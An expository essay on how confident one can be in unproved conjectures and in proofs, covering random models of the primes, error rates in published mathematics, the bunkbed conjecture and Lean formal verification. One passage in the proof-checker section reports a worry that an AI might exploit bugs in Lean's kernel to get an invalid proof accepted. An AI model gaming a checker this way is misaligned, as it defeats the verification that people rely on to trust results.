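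Harald Cramér proposed the best-known model of the primes in 1936. Imagine going through the whole numbers and putting each number n into a set with probability 1/ln n, independently of the rest. The set thins out at the same rate as the primes. *Goldbach* (2019), a post on Lipton's blog, applies the model to the Fermat numbers, 2^(2^n) + 1. The first five (3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537) are prime. Pierre de Fermat thought that all the others were too, but Euler found that the next one is 641 × 6,700,417. In the model, the chance that a Fermat number is prime is about 1/(2^n ln 2), which halves at each step, so the expected number of Fermat primes is

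**(1/ln 2) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2/ln 2 ≈ 2.9**

The Fermat numbers after the one Euler factored contribute only 0.045 to this total. If the model is reliable, the conjecture that there are no more Fermat primes has a better than 95% chance of being true.

### Goldbach's conjecture

Stuart Armstrong made a similar estimate for Goldbach's conjecture. There are about N/ln N primes below N. Adding every one of them to every other gives about (N/ln N)² sums, all below 2N. Suppose that each sum is equally likely to be any number below 2N. It then misses N with probability 1 − 1/(2N), and all the sums miss N with probability

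**(1 − 1/(2N))^((N/ln N)²) ≈ exp(−N/(2 ln² N))**

The approximation works because (1 − 1/(2N))^(2N) is close to 1/e, and the exponent is 2N multiplied by N/(2 ln² N). For N = 1,000 the chance of a miss is about 3 in 100,000, and it shrinks quickly as N grows. Multiplying the chances of success for every N from 1,000 upward gives about 0.996.

This formula is too crude in three ways. It counts 3 + 7 and 7 + 3 separately, which doubles the number of attempts. It ignores that all primes except 2 are odd, so nearly all the sums are even, and each is twice as likely to equal an even N as the formula assumes. It also spreads the sums evenly, although they cluster around N, just as two dice total 7 more often than 2 or 12, and this doubles the chance again. Correcting all three changes the exponent to N/ln² N for even N and lowers the chance of a failure anywhere above 1,000 from about 4 in 1,000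 to about 3 in 100 million.

The corrected exponent is also the expected number of ways to write N as a sum of two primes. It is 118 for N = 10,000 and 5,239 for N = 1,000,000, and the true counts are 127 and 5,402.

Gowers describes a more accurate model, which excludes numbers with small divisors and gives the remaining numbers a higher chance of being prime to compensate. It predicts that an even number has about twice as many pairs of primes adding up to it if it is divisible by 3. If N is a multiple of 3 and p is a prime other than 3, then N − p can't be a multiple of 3, which makes it more likely to be prime. For example, 90 can be written in nine ways, while 88 and 92 can each be written in four (90 also gains from being a multiple of 5). Gowers thinks the accuracy of such predictions leaves virtually no doubt about Goldbach's conjecture. They are more precise and broader than the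 conjecture, so they had many more opportunities to be wrong.

The computer search stopped at 4 × 10^18. Even without the correction, Armstrong's formula gives the next even number a chance of failure that starts with more than 470 trillion zeros after the decimal point. Adding the chances for all larger numbers hardly changes this, so any remaining doubt about the conjecture has to come from doubt about the model.

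People who quote probabilities from random models sometimes overlook that they are conditional on the model. *Logical Probability of Goldbach's Conjecture* reports a calculation by Neil Sheldon that puts the chance of a counterexample above two million below 10^−4656, and treats numbers of this size as the chance that the conjecture is false. A commenter objected that these numbers are conditional on there being no rule that governs which numbers are sums of two primes.

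The model also does badly with small numbers. Armstrong's formula gives 100 a 9% chance of having no pair of primes that sum to it, although it has six. If the product starts at 2 instead of 1,000, the chance that every number passes is about 10^−15. The three corrections raise this to about 1 in 20, which is still low given that every number checked so far has passed. This is partly because N/ln N undercounts small primes, giving about 22 below 100 when there are 25. The error matters little in practice, because people can check small numbers directly and use the model only for the rest.

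### Sums of powers

Fermat's last theorem is a useful test of the method because mathematicians now know the answer. Take an exponent n and a number z. There are about z² pairs of numbers x and y up to z, and their sums xⁿ + yⁿ are at most 2zⁿ. If the sums fell at random in that range, one of them would equal zⁿ with probability about

**z² / (2zⁿ) = 1 / (2z^(n−2))**

Adding this over every exponent from 4 upward gives 1/(2z(z − 1)), and adding that over every z from 2 upward gives an expected total of exactly 1/2 counterexample. Values of z above 1,000 contribute only 0.0005 to this total, so a modest search that found none would have made the theorem look very likely centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it.

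Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) made this estimate more carefully in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Their presumption is that if nobody knows of a connection between two events, the best guess at the chance of both is the product of their separate chances, and that this guess should be revised if someone finds a connection. They started with a 2.8% chance that some fourth power is the sum of two others, 0.14% for fifth powers and 0.005% for all higher powers together. Then they looked for connections that would change the figure for fourth powers.

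| What they took into account | Chance of a solution for fourth powers |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2.8% |
| There is no solution in which the larger of the two numbers is 6 | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution through by any number gives another, so only solutions without a common factor count | 1.4% |
| Both the sums and the fourth powers are more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers always leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

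The revisions go in both directions and never change the overall conclusion. After checking a modest number of small cases, Christiano and colleagues become 99.99% confident that no exponent above 3 has a solution.

The method fails for exponent 3. The chances are now 1/(2z), and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so the model gives a probability of 1 that some cube is the sum of two others. The expected number of solutions among numbers up to a million is about three. There are none, which would happen by luck about 5% of the time. The cases aren't independent, because a formula turns any solution into a larger one. With much more work, mathematicians can show that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through this formula. Since there are no small solutions, there are no solutions at all.

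The same infinite sum appears in Euler's conjecture that it takes at least n smaller nth powers to make an nth power. With n − 1 terms there are about z^(n−1) combinations aimed at a target of size zⁿ, so the chance of a hit is some constant divided by z. The model therefore predicts that the conjecture fails for every n from 3 upward. For n = 3 the conjecture is Fermat's last theorem for cubes, and the prediction is wrong. For fifth powers Lander and Parkin's equation showed that it is right. Noam Elkies refuted the conjecture for fourth powers in 1988, and Roger Frye found the smallest counterexample:

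95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

The size of these numbers also fits the model. The sum of 1/z for every z up to 422,481 is only about 13.5, so solutions should be very sparse. An early search that found none was therefore weak evidence for Euler's conjecture, and anyone could have known this in advance by computing the sum.

Armstrong used the method to conjecture that an nth power is never the sum of fewer than n/2 smaller nth powers. Fermat's last theorem proves this for n up to 6. For larger n, the chances of a counterexample add up to a finite number.

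### Does "random" mean "unprovable"?

In 2005 the physicist Freeman Dyson said he believed, but thought nobody could prove, that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five. For example, reversing 131,072, a power of two, gives 270,131, which isn't a power of five. On average, about 3.3 powers of two and 1.4 powers of five have d digits, out of 9 × 10^(d−1) numbers of that length. If the digits were random, the expected number of matches of length d would be about 0.53/10^(d−1). Adding this up from ten digits onward gives about 0.6 in a billion. Anyone can check the shorter powers by hand, so Dyson put the chance of any match at less than one in a billion.

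He then argued that the statement can't be proved. A proof would have to use some non-random property of the digits, and under his assumption they have none, so the statement would be true only because the odds favour it.

This step uses "random" in two senses. The estimate requires only that nobody knows of a pattern that makes a match more likely. The claim about proof requires that no usable pattern exists, which is a much stronger condition, and the digits do have patterns. Every power of five above 25 ends in 125 or 625, so a matching power of two would have to begin with 521 or 526. That rules out most powers of two, including 524,288, but not all of them. Perhaps no combination of such facts rules out all of them, but we can't tell from how small the sum is.

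Dyson's own note for experts shows the difficulty. If powers of three replace powers of five, the same calculation gives a similarly tiny chance of a match. Yet one line is enough to prove that no match exists. Reversing a number's digits doesn't change whether it is divisible by 3, so the reverse of a power of three can't be a power of two. Someone who didn't know the test for divisibility by 3 could have followed Dyson's reasoning and called this statement unprovable too.

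A small sum is a good reason to expect a conjecture to be true, but two larger theorems also suggest that it is a poor reason to expect that no proof exists. Fermat's last theorem for exponents above 3 and the weak form of Goldbach's conjecture were both very likely to be true on the odds alone, the latter because three primes give many more combinations than two. Wiles proved the first, and Helfgott proved the second.

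Armstrong thought Fermat's last theorem was the likely outcome and that Wiles had shown nothing unexpected prevented it. He thought the proof was so hard because it had to establish an absence of structure without knowing what the structure might have been. One of his readers replied that this was diametrically wrong, because Wiles had proved that a very rigid structure exists, in which a large class of elliptic curves (curves given by certain cubic equations) correspond to objects called modular forms. Other mathematicians had already shown that Fermat's last theorem would follow from this.

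The reader offered a simpler comparison, the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = −zⁿ for even n. A probabilistic count correctly suggests that large exponents have no solutions apart from zeros, but the reason is that even powers are never negative. Nobody would describe that as an absence of structure. Armstrong answered that Wiles had proved that structure exists in one area and, as a result, is absent in another.

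Both descriptions fit the proof, but the reader's is more useful for deciding how confident to be. The model's answer was right for exponents above 3, even though it left out the structure that Wiles used. For cubes, its answer was wrong because it left out a structure. Before there is a proof, the person doing the sum can't tell whether a missing structure would change the answer.

### Where models of the primes go wrong

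The clearest failures come from divisibility. Under the presumption of independence, there should be about N/ln² N pairs of neighbouring numbers up to N that are both prime, and infinitely many altogether. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, since one of any two neighbours is even. For primes that differ by 2, correcting for divisibility changes the estimate much less. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. After similar adjustments for 3, 5 and so on, the estimate rises by about 30%.

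Chebyshev's bias is harder to foresee. Dividing an odd prime by 4 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3, and there is no obvious reason for either to be more common. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that 3 is slightly more common. Up to 100, 13 primes leave a remainder of 3 and 11 leave 1. The primes with remainder 1 first outnumber those with remainder 3 at 26,861. If a fair coin toss decided each prime's remainder, remainder 3 would go that long without falling behind only about 1.5% of the time.

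This happens because primes and their powers, taken together, divide evenly between the two remainders in a suitable sense. The square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves must leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often to compensate. A coin-tossing model leaves this out, and it would have given a badly wrong location for the first counterexample to the conjecture that remainder 3 never falls behind. The effect is tiny compared with the number of primes, so it matters for conjectures about close races, such as Pólya's, but not for Goldbach's.

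In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that Cramér's model is wrong about primes in short intervals, even among arbitrarily large numbers. Near x, about one number in ln x is prime, so the interval from x to x + (ln x)³ should contain about (ln x)² primes. In Cramér's model, the ratio of the count to this estimate approaches 1 as x grows. Maier showed that the real count is too high by at least some fixed percentage for infinitely many x, and too low by at least some fixed percentage for infinitely many others. His proof uses the fact that the numbers left after removing all multiples of small primes are spread slightly unevenly.

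Maier's theorem affects where random models predict that a conjecture will fail. In Cramér's model, the longest gaps between primes near x are about (ln x)². Andrew Granville changed the model to allow for small divisors, and his version predicts some gaps about 12% longer. A conjecture that all gaps beyond some point are shorter than 1.05 × (ln x)² is therefore true in Cramér's model and false in Granville's. The two models are hard to test by computer because the difference may appear only among very large numbers.

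Christiano and colleagues note that mathematicians usually trust Cramér's model only for "global" questions, and decide informally which questions are global. Goldbach's conjecture seems to be global, because the primes that could sum to a given even number are spread across the whole range below it, but that judgement can't be derived from the model.

### From the model's probability to a credence

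One of Armstrong's readers objected to the whole procedure because the rarity of counterexamples in random sets is a fact about random sets, not the primes. Calling the conjecture "probably true" on that basis uses "probably" to mean both the proportion of random sets that satisfy the conjecture and a person's uncertainty about one particular set.

The objection is correct about the calculation. The 0.996 means that if someone drew many random sets with the same density as the primes, about 99.6% of those that passed up to 1,000 would pass for all larger numbers too. Armstrong himself restated the conjecture as the claim that the primes are typical of such sets in how their members sum in pairs. To turn 0.996 into a credence, one must also judge how likely the primes are to be typical in this respect.

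Christiano and colleagues make the same distinction between chance, which the model measures, and the possibility that someone will notice a connection the model left out, which its probabilities don't cover. The model can therefore give a probability of 1 to a false statement, as it did for cubes and for neighbouring primes. Such a figure is unsuitable as a person's own credence, because no evidence short of a refutation could then lower it.

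The two kinds of uncertainty can go into one calculation. Suppose that someone has seen Goldbach's conjecture hold up to 1,000. They give 0.95 to the corrected model being a good guide from there on, 0.025 to a hidden pattern that produces a counterexample, and 0.025 to a hidden pattern that doesn't. Their credence in the conjecture is 0.975, ignoring the model's 3 in 100 million. They have no idea where a hidden pattern would take effect, so for that case they use the slow prior. On that prior, a false conjecture that has survived three digits has a 13/28 chance, or about 0.46, of surviving eighteen. After the search their credence is

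**0.975 / (0.975 + 0.025 × 0.46) ≈ 0.988**

The model accounts for most of this confidence, and the search adds a little by making a hidden pattern less likely. The same search can be worth much more for one conjecture than for another because conjectures can fail in different ways. If a conjecture could fail only by accident, and the chances shrink quickly, any failure would almost certainly come early, as the fast prior assumes. A failure caused by a pattern nobody has found might come at any size. The no-miracle principle applies to this second possibility, but the person still has to choose the 0.025.

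### Attempts to make the method exact

Christiano and colleagues wanted to replace these judgements with rules. They estimated, from a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. Arguments from Cramér's model alone were enough for about 30%. They warn against taking the figures too seriously, because they judged for themselves which arguments were convincing.

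The presumption also gives probabilities outside number theory, including some that are close to neither 0 nor 1. For example, SHA-256 is a function that scrambles data into 256 binary digits. If its outputs behave randomly, each of the 2^256 inputs of 256 digits has a 1 in 2^256 chance of producing all zeros, so the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

Christiano and colleagues hoped for a program they call a heuristic estimator, which would take a statement and a set of arguments about it and return a probability. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a valid proof before it can confirm a statement, an estimator would always return a number and would revise it as people supplied more arguments. It should agree with proofs, give probabilities that add up correctly, ignore irrelevant arguments, and multiply the probabilities of two statements when no argument connects them.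 They knew of no program that did all this.

They reject one candidate that is close to the fifty-fifty rule. It returns the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds on a quantity, so every unsettled yes-or-no question gets 1/2. This is inconsistent in the same way as giving 1/2 to each possible digit of π. Their own best attempt, which tracks selected connections between quantities, also fails because it sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

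Even an ideal estimator wouldn't improve with every argument. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and nobody knows which. The best guess for their sum is 0. If someone proves that A is 1, the best guess becomes 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has moved the guess further from it. Someone who chose which arguments to present could therefore mislead an estimator even if every argument were valid. Human readers can be misled in the same way, since they usually hear about a conjecture from someone who already has a view. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes the further condition that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

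The Alignment Research Center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* considers a narrower question, whether every outrageous coincidence has an explanation that a computer can check. It uses reversible circuits, which scramble a string of 3n binary digits in a way that can be undone. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that does too. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. A random scrambling should produce about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of none is about 10^−445. Some circuits, such as one that turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, have the property for an obvious reason.

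The conjecture is that some fast checking program accepts at least one short explanation for each circuit with this property, but accepts none for 99% of random circuits. The 1% allowance is essential because changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most specialists doubt. Like Dyson, the Center suspects that its conjecture is unprovable if true, because it expects that nobody could prove that no circuit has the property by luck.

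The Center is interested in this because of its work on AI. A trained neural network performs far better than a random one, and the Center hopes that such surprising behaviour always has an explanation in the network's structure. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when random neural networks give nearly independent outputs, so that researchers could state the conjecture for networks instead of circuits. They think that if the conjecture is false, that would be evidence that circuits nobody can explain are common.

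Another result makes the conjecture easier to attack. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Anyone who accepts the assumption can't coherently be more confident in the weakened form than in the stronger versions. Under that assumption, a counterexample to any stronger version would also refute the weakened form.

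By 2026 the Alignment Research Center was stating its general belief more cautiously. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that heuristic arguments can be badly wrong, and maintains only that when one fails, a more sophisticated argument explains the failure. Chebyshev's bias and the missing sums of cubes both fit this claim. But it is hard to test, because anyone can say that an unexplained failure has an explanation nobody has found yet. A researcher who had worked with the Center was afterwards unconvinced that statistical and logical reasoning can be merged into a single language.

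One of the more precise versions has failed. The Center's matching sampling principle is that for any computation with random inputs, some method of analysing the computation estimates its average output at least as well as running it on random samples does. A stronger version was that some method always does better by a specified margin. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, found such methods for several kinds of problem, including estimating the fraction of solutions to random logical formulas. On 4 December 2026 they also reported a counterexample to the general claim, which an internal OpenAI model had found. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, but it does make it less likely. Someone who had given the original principle a probability of 0.7 and the stronger version 0.4 should now give the original (0.7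 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.5.

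## How certain does a proof make a theorem?

On the proof-only view, a proof takes confidence in a conjecture straight to 1. For a valid proof this is right, because true axioms and sound steps can't lead to a false conclusion. But what readers have in front of them is a text, and they can only have some credence, v, that it is a valid proof. If it isn't, the theorem may still be true. Let t be their credence in the theorem in that case. Then

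**credence in the theorem = v + (1 − v) × t**

Someone who is 95% confident that a proof is valid, and who would give the theorem a 50% chance of being true if the proof were invalid, is 97.5% confident in the theorem. If other evidence raises that 50% to 90%, their confidence in the theorem rises to 99.5%. The evidence people had before the proof therefore still counts afterwards. It also limits how confident they can be in the proof, because a false statement has no valid proof, so nobody can coherently trust a proof more than its conclusion.

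### How often published proofs are wrong

Hardly anyone has counted the errors in published mathematics papers. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport knew of no other published figures when he wrote *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022), which reports on a small sample of 84 papers that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, reviewed for *Mathematical Reviews*. Bergman read them carefully, which is unusual for a reviewer. His reviews described a serious error in 28 of the papers. In 11 of those a result was incorrect, and in the other 17 the fault lay in the proof. In the formula, v is then 56/84 and t is 17/28, which gives a credence of about 0.87 that a result from such a paper is correct.

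In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), Lamport apologised for having told audiences that a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems, because that figure includes papers where only the proof was wrong. He warns that the papers counted all come from one field and that judging what counts as an error is subjective. He takes some comfort from having reached the same count twice, about 25 years apart, but he settled one borderline case so that the totals agreed. Of the eight incorrect results in the first 51 reviews, two were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors.

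Anecdotes support this too. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects them, repeats a remark by Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that most new results are true but perhaps half the proofs are wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers when German mathematicians were preparing his collected works. She could repair everything without major changes to the theorems, except for one supposed proof of the continuum hypothesis. Theorems can survive errors in their proofs because mathematicians usually try to prove statements they already have other reasons to believe.

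AI systems can now check far more papers than Bergman could, but their error counts are hard to interpret. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used one to check tens of thousands of papers and reported errors in 3.6% to 13.6% of them, depending on the field. However, the system was wrong about four of the seven papers by Euler in which it reported errors, and Rivin gives the rate for category theory as 0% in one place and 6.1% in another. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested AI checkers on papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. Even after eight attempts, the checkers missed about 40% of the known errors, and they also reported several errors per paper that matched none of the known ones. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, got better results on a smaller scale. He used AI to check a few dozen papers.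 It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five.

Even the best journals print false theorems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes translating 50 theorems from that journal into a language computers can check. Seven were false as printed, mostly because the papers had left out a trivial assumption. Such omissions hardly matter, but some errors can't be repaired. A list kept by the mathematician Daniel J. Bernstein includes Semyon Alesker's 2007 retraction of a theorem from the same journal, with the comment "We do not know if Theorem A is true".

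### The classification of finite simple groups

In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein announced that mathematicians had finished classifying the finite simple groups, and that there were none besides the known infinite families and the 26 sporadic groups. About a hundred people had contributed to the proof, which ran to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles.

One part of the classification, on the quasithin groups, was unfinished. These groups are, roughly, too small for the general methods to work on. Geoffrey Mason had written a manuscript of about 800 pages on them, but it was incomplete and never published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a new proof of more than 1,200 pages and found no new group. That year, Aschbacher wrote that ten years earlier he had often called the classification a theorem, although he knew that formally it wasn't one. In 2008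 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon dealt with another case, which had been left out of the proof because of a miscalculation about one of Mathieu's groups.

Someone who stays at even odds until a conjecture is proved would have gone from 0.5 to 1 in 1983, back to 0.5 on hearing about the gap, and up to 1 again in 2004. That is hard to defend, because the rest of the proof still showed that any missing group had to be quasithin, and Mason had dealt with much of the quasithin case. But several sporadic groups are quasithin, including J4, the last to be discovered, so the gap was in a case where exceptions do occur. Someone who saw a 3% chance of another exception there should have stayed near 0.97 throughout and used the theorem with a little care.

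The length of the proof is a separate worry. If each of 10,000 pages independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious error, the chance that the proof had none would be only about 37%. Aschbacher accepted in 2005 that a proof this long almost certainly contains errors, but he thought any single error was very likely to be easy to repair, and concluded that the theorem was almost certainly true. His conclusion depends on how many errors there are and how likely each is to be beyond repair. If there are 1,000 errors and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being beyond repair, the chance that all of them can be fixed is about 90%. If each has a 1 in a million chance, it is 99.9%.

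By November 2026 the company Axiom had announced a computer-checked proof of the classification. The check removes the worry about mistakes on individual pages, but leaves a question about what the computer checked.

### Tests with a known chance of error

People estimate a proof's chance of being wrong from experience, but for some evidence that isn't proof, they can calculate an upper limit on the chance of error. The standard example is the Miller–Rabin test, which checks for signs that an odd number n isn't prime.

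To test whether an odd number n is prime, we can halve n − 1 until we reach an odd number d. We then pick a at random from 1 to n − 1, find the remainder when a^d is divided by n, and keep squaring, taking the remainder each time, until the exponent reaches n − 1. If n is prime, the last remainder must be 1, and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1. So the list must start with 1 or contain n − 1. For n = 561, d is 35, and choosing a = 2 gives 263, 166, 67, 1, 1. Since 67² leaves a remainder of 1 and 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 is not prime (it is 3 × 11 × 17).

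Michael Rabin proved that a composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices of a. A composite number therefore passes k independent rounds with probability at most 4^(−k), so s in the updating formula is at least 1 − 4^(−k), whatever number is tested. Rabin's theorem guarantees this bound, whereas the value of s for Goldbach's conjecture was a guess.

The 4^(−k) limits the chance that a composite number passes k rounds, which differs from the chance that a number which has passed is composite. Roughly 1 in 345 odd numbers with about 300 digits is prime. A composite has at most a 1 in 64 chance of passing three rounds, but composites are so much more common that the formula guarantees a credence of only 0.16 that a number which passes is prime. (Large random composites almost never pass even one round, so the true figure is much higher.) After 50 rounds, the formula leaves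 a chance of at most about 3 in 10^28 that the number is composite, and no one would claim to be that sure of a long published proof.

The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that mathematicians have no epistemic reason, meaning none connected with finding out what is true, to reject probabilistic evidence while accepting proofs. He looked for each fault that people find in probabilistic evidence in proofs that mathematicians accept. A long proof might also be mistaken. Some proofs that work through hundreds of cases also don't explain why the result is true, and people may also be unable to check by hand the proofs that rely on computers.

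Kenny Easwaran replied in 2009 that proofs are transferable, unlike random tests. An expert can be convinced by working through a proof, without trusting its author. To be convinced by a report of 50 successful rounds, the expert must also trust that the writer chose the values of a at random. This difference is real, because a writer could report only the rounds that a composite number passes. For example, 2047 is 23 × 89, but it passes with a = 2, because 2^11 is 2048, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2047. Jeffrey Jackson answered in the same year that random arguments are transferable on any suitable definition. Readers can at least repeat this test with their own random numbers, which takes much less time than working through a long proof.

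Easwaran's point explains why journals might want proofs even if individual readers don't need them. It doesn't give someone who has run the test a reason to be less confident in the result. A more serious limitation is that the test deals with only one number at a time. When a claim covers infinitely many numbers, people can't sample all the cases evenly, and nobody has proved that if Goldbach's conjecture were false, it would fail for at least three quarters of the numbers they tried.

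### The bunkbed conjecture

In 2022 Igor Pak, a mathematician at UCLA, set out to refute the bunkbed conjecture, a claim in probability that Pieter Kasteleyn proposed in the 1980s and that seemed obvious to almost everyone else. It concerns a network of points and lines with a copy directly above it, where vertical posts join some points to their copies. A coin toss for each line in both layers decides whether that line is erased, but the posts always stay. The conjecture was that a point u in the lower layer is always at least as likely to remain connected to another lower point v as to the copy of v above it.

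Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2024) report in *The bunkbed conjecture is false* that they checked every connected network with up to eight points by computer and found no exception. They then used a neural network to generate networks with 20 or 30 points and estimated the two probabilities from 4,000 random trials each. The difference shrank below 0.01, about the size of the sampling error, but the estimate for the lower route was always higher. They gave up after six runs.

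They had also realised that finding a counterexample might not have helped. The lines of a 100-line network can be kept or removed in about 10^30 combinations, too many to check, so they could have confirmed a counterexample only by sampling. According to Quanta Magazine's *Math's 'Bunkbed Conjecture' Has Been Debunked* (2024), they could have been more than 99.99% confident in anything the neural network found, but they doubted that a prestigious journal would accept this as a proof, and two of them would soon be looking for jobs. They never found such a counterexample, though people sometimes tell the story as if they had found one and put it aside.

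A figure like 99.99% would also have needed careful interpretation. If it means that an ordinary network would look like a counterexample by chance once in 10,000 times, then a search through thousands of networks would probably turn up a false alarm. Suppose each network had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a real counterexample, and a real one would always show up. A network that looked like a counterexample would then have only about a 0.91 probability of being one. New trials on that network alone could bring this probability as close to 1 as anyone wanted.

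In June 2024 Lawrence Hollom refuted a version of the conjecture in which connections join three points at a time, with an example where the upper route has probability 13/64 and the lower one 12/64. Gladkov and colleagues replaced each triple connection with a large cluster of ordinary lines that behaves almost identically. In October they published an ordinary proof that the resulting network, with 7,222 points and 14,442 lines, is a counterexample. The two probabilities differ by less than 10^−4331. Even in a version with 82 points the difference is around 10^−47. Detecting it by sampling would take about 10^94 trials, because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. The thousands of trials that favoured the conjecture were therefore very weak evidence for it.

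Whether journals should accept a statistical counterexample remains open. In *Quanta Magazine*, Doron Zeilberger expects mathematicians to accept probabilistic proofs within 50 years, while Noga Alon worries that such proofs would give less understanding. Pak suggests separate journals for them. In 2003 the referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published it. That is a hundred times as much doubt as Gladkov and colleagues would have had, so a demand for certainty alone doesn't explain the present practice. The referees doubted that they had caught every mistake, but someone could later find a missed mistake and perhaps repair it, whereas a sampling error leaves no faulty step to find.

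### What a proof checker establishes

Hales responded to the referees by spending more than a decade on a formal proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which in practice requires a computer. In the program Lean, a small component called the kernel checks every step. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that only the kernel has to be trustworthy, so the proof can come from anywhere, including an AI system.

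The largest test of this arrangement so far is Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about 17 million lines of Lean. The day after he released it, the developers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog: the formal statement has to be the right one, the code has to compile, it has to prove that statement, and the proof has to be valid.

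The statement matters because a computer will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's last theorem that looks correct at a glance but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but a mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the weaker statement can still be proved. Even careful people often make such mistakes. In the project on the *Annals of Mathematics*, AI checks found mistranslations in 11 of the 50 statements after people had reviewed them all. OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code in October 2026, and the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the main theorem, although OpenAI never said that it did.

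In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the short statement that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Experts in number theory and in Lean had examined this statement long before there was a proof. To make sure that Alpöge's code proved it, the two communities put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched his theorem exactly.

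The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check against the intended theorem. It depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If the definition of the Monster were wrong, for instance, the real Monster would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and couldn't be proved. This reasoning applies only to mistakes that make the list too short. If a definition let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker than intended but could still be proved.

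A checker could still accept an invalid proof. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI systems became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, though Breitner hasn't seen one do so without being asked. He responded with con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. The communities checked the Riemann proof with con-leche, Lean's official kernel, a second verified checker and several others that outsiders had written in different programming languages. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file for these programs to check.

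If three checkers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing an invalid proof, and their faults were independent, all three would pass it one time in a billion. This calculation leaves out mistakes they share, such as a wrong definition in Mathlib, but very little doubt remains for a statement that so many experts have read.

Alpöge's proof shows that mathematicians can be certain of a theorem without understanding its proof well. He published the code with a four-page note and no paper, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) that a prose version exists, but that he thought it too long to be worth releasing, at more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years. The checkers confirm that each step follows, but they don't identify which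 ideas matter or where else those ideas might work. That is why the human proof reported in Quanta Magazine's column is valuable, even though it can hardly make anyone more confident in the theorem.

The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the Riemann hypothesis when nobody understood why it was true, which also strengthens Fallis's case. Alon worried that probabilistic proofs give less understanding, but whether evidence should make people certain can't depend on how much understanding it gives them.

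### Can a credence reach 1?

Buzzard said he was "99.9% sure" of the original proof of Fermat's last theorem, and he repeated the figure in Xena's *FLT* (2026) after an Anthropic model had formalised the proof. He thought most number theorists were 100% sure. Whether anyone should be 100% sure of a theorem depends on people as well as mathematics.

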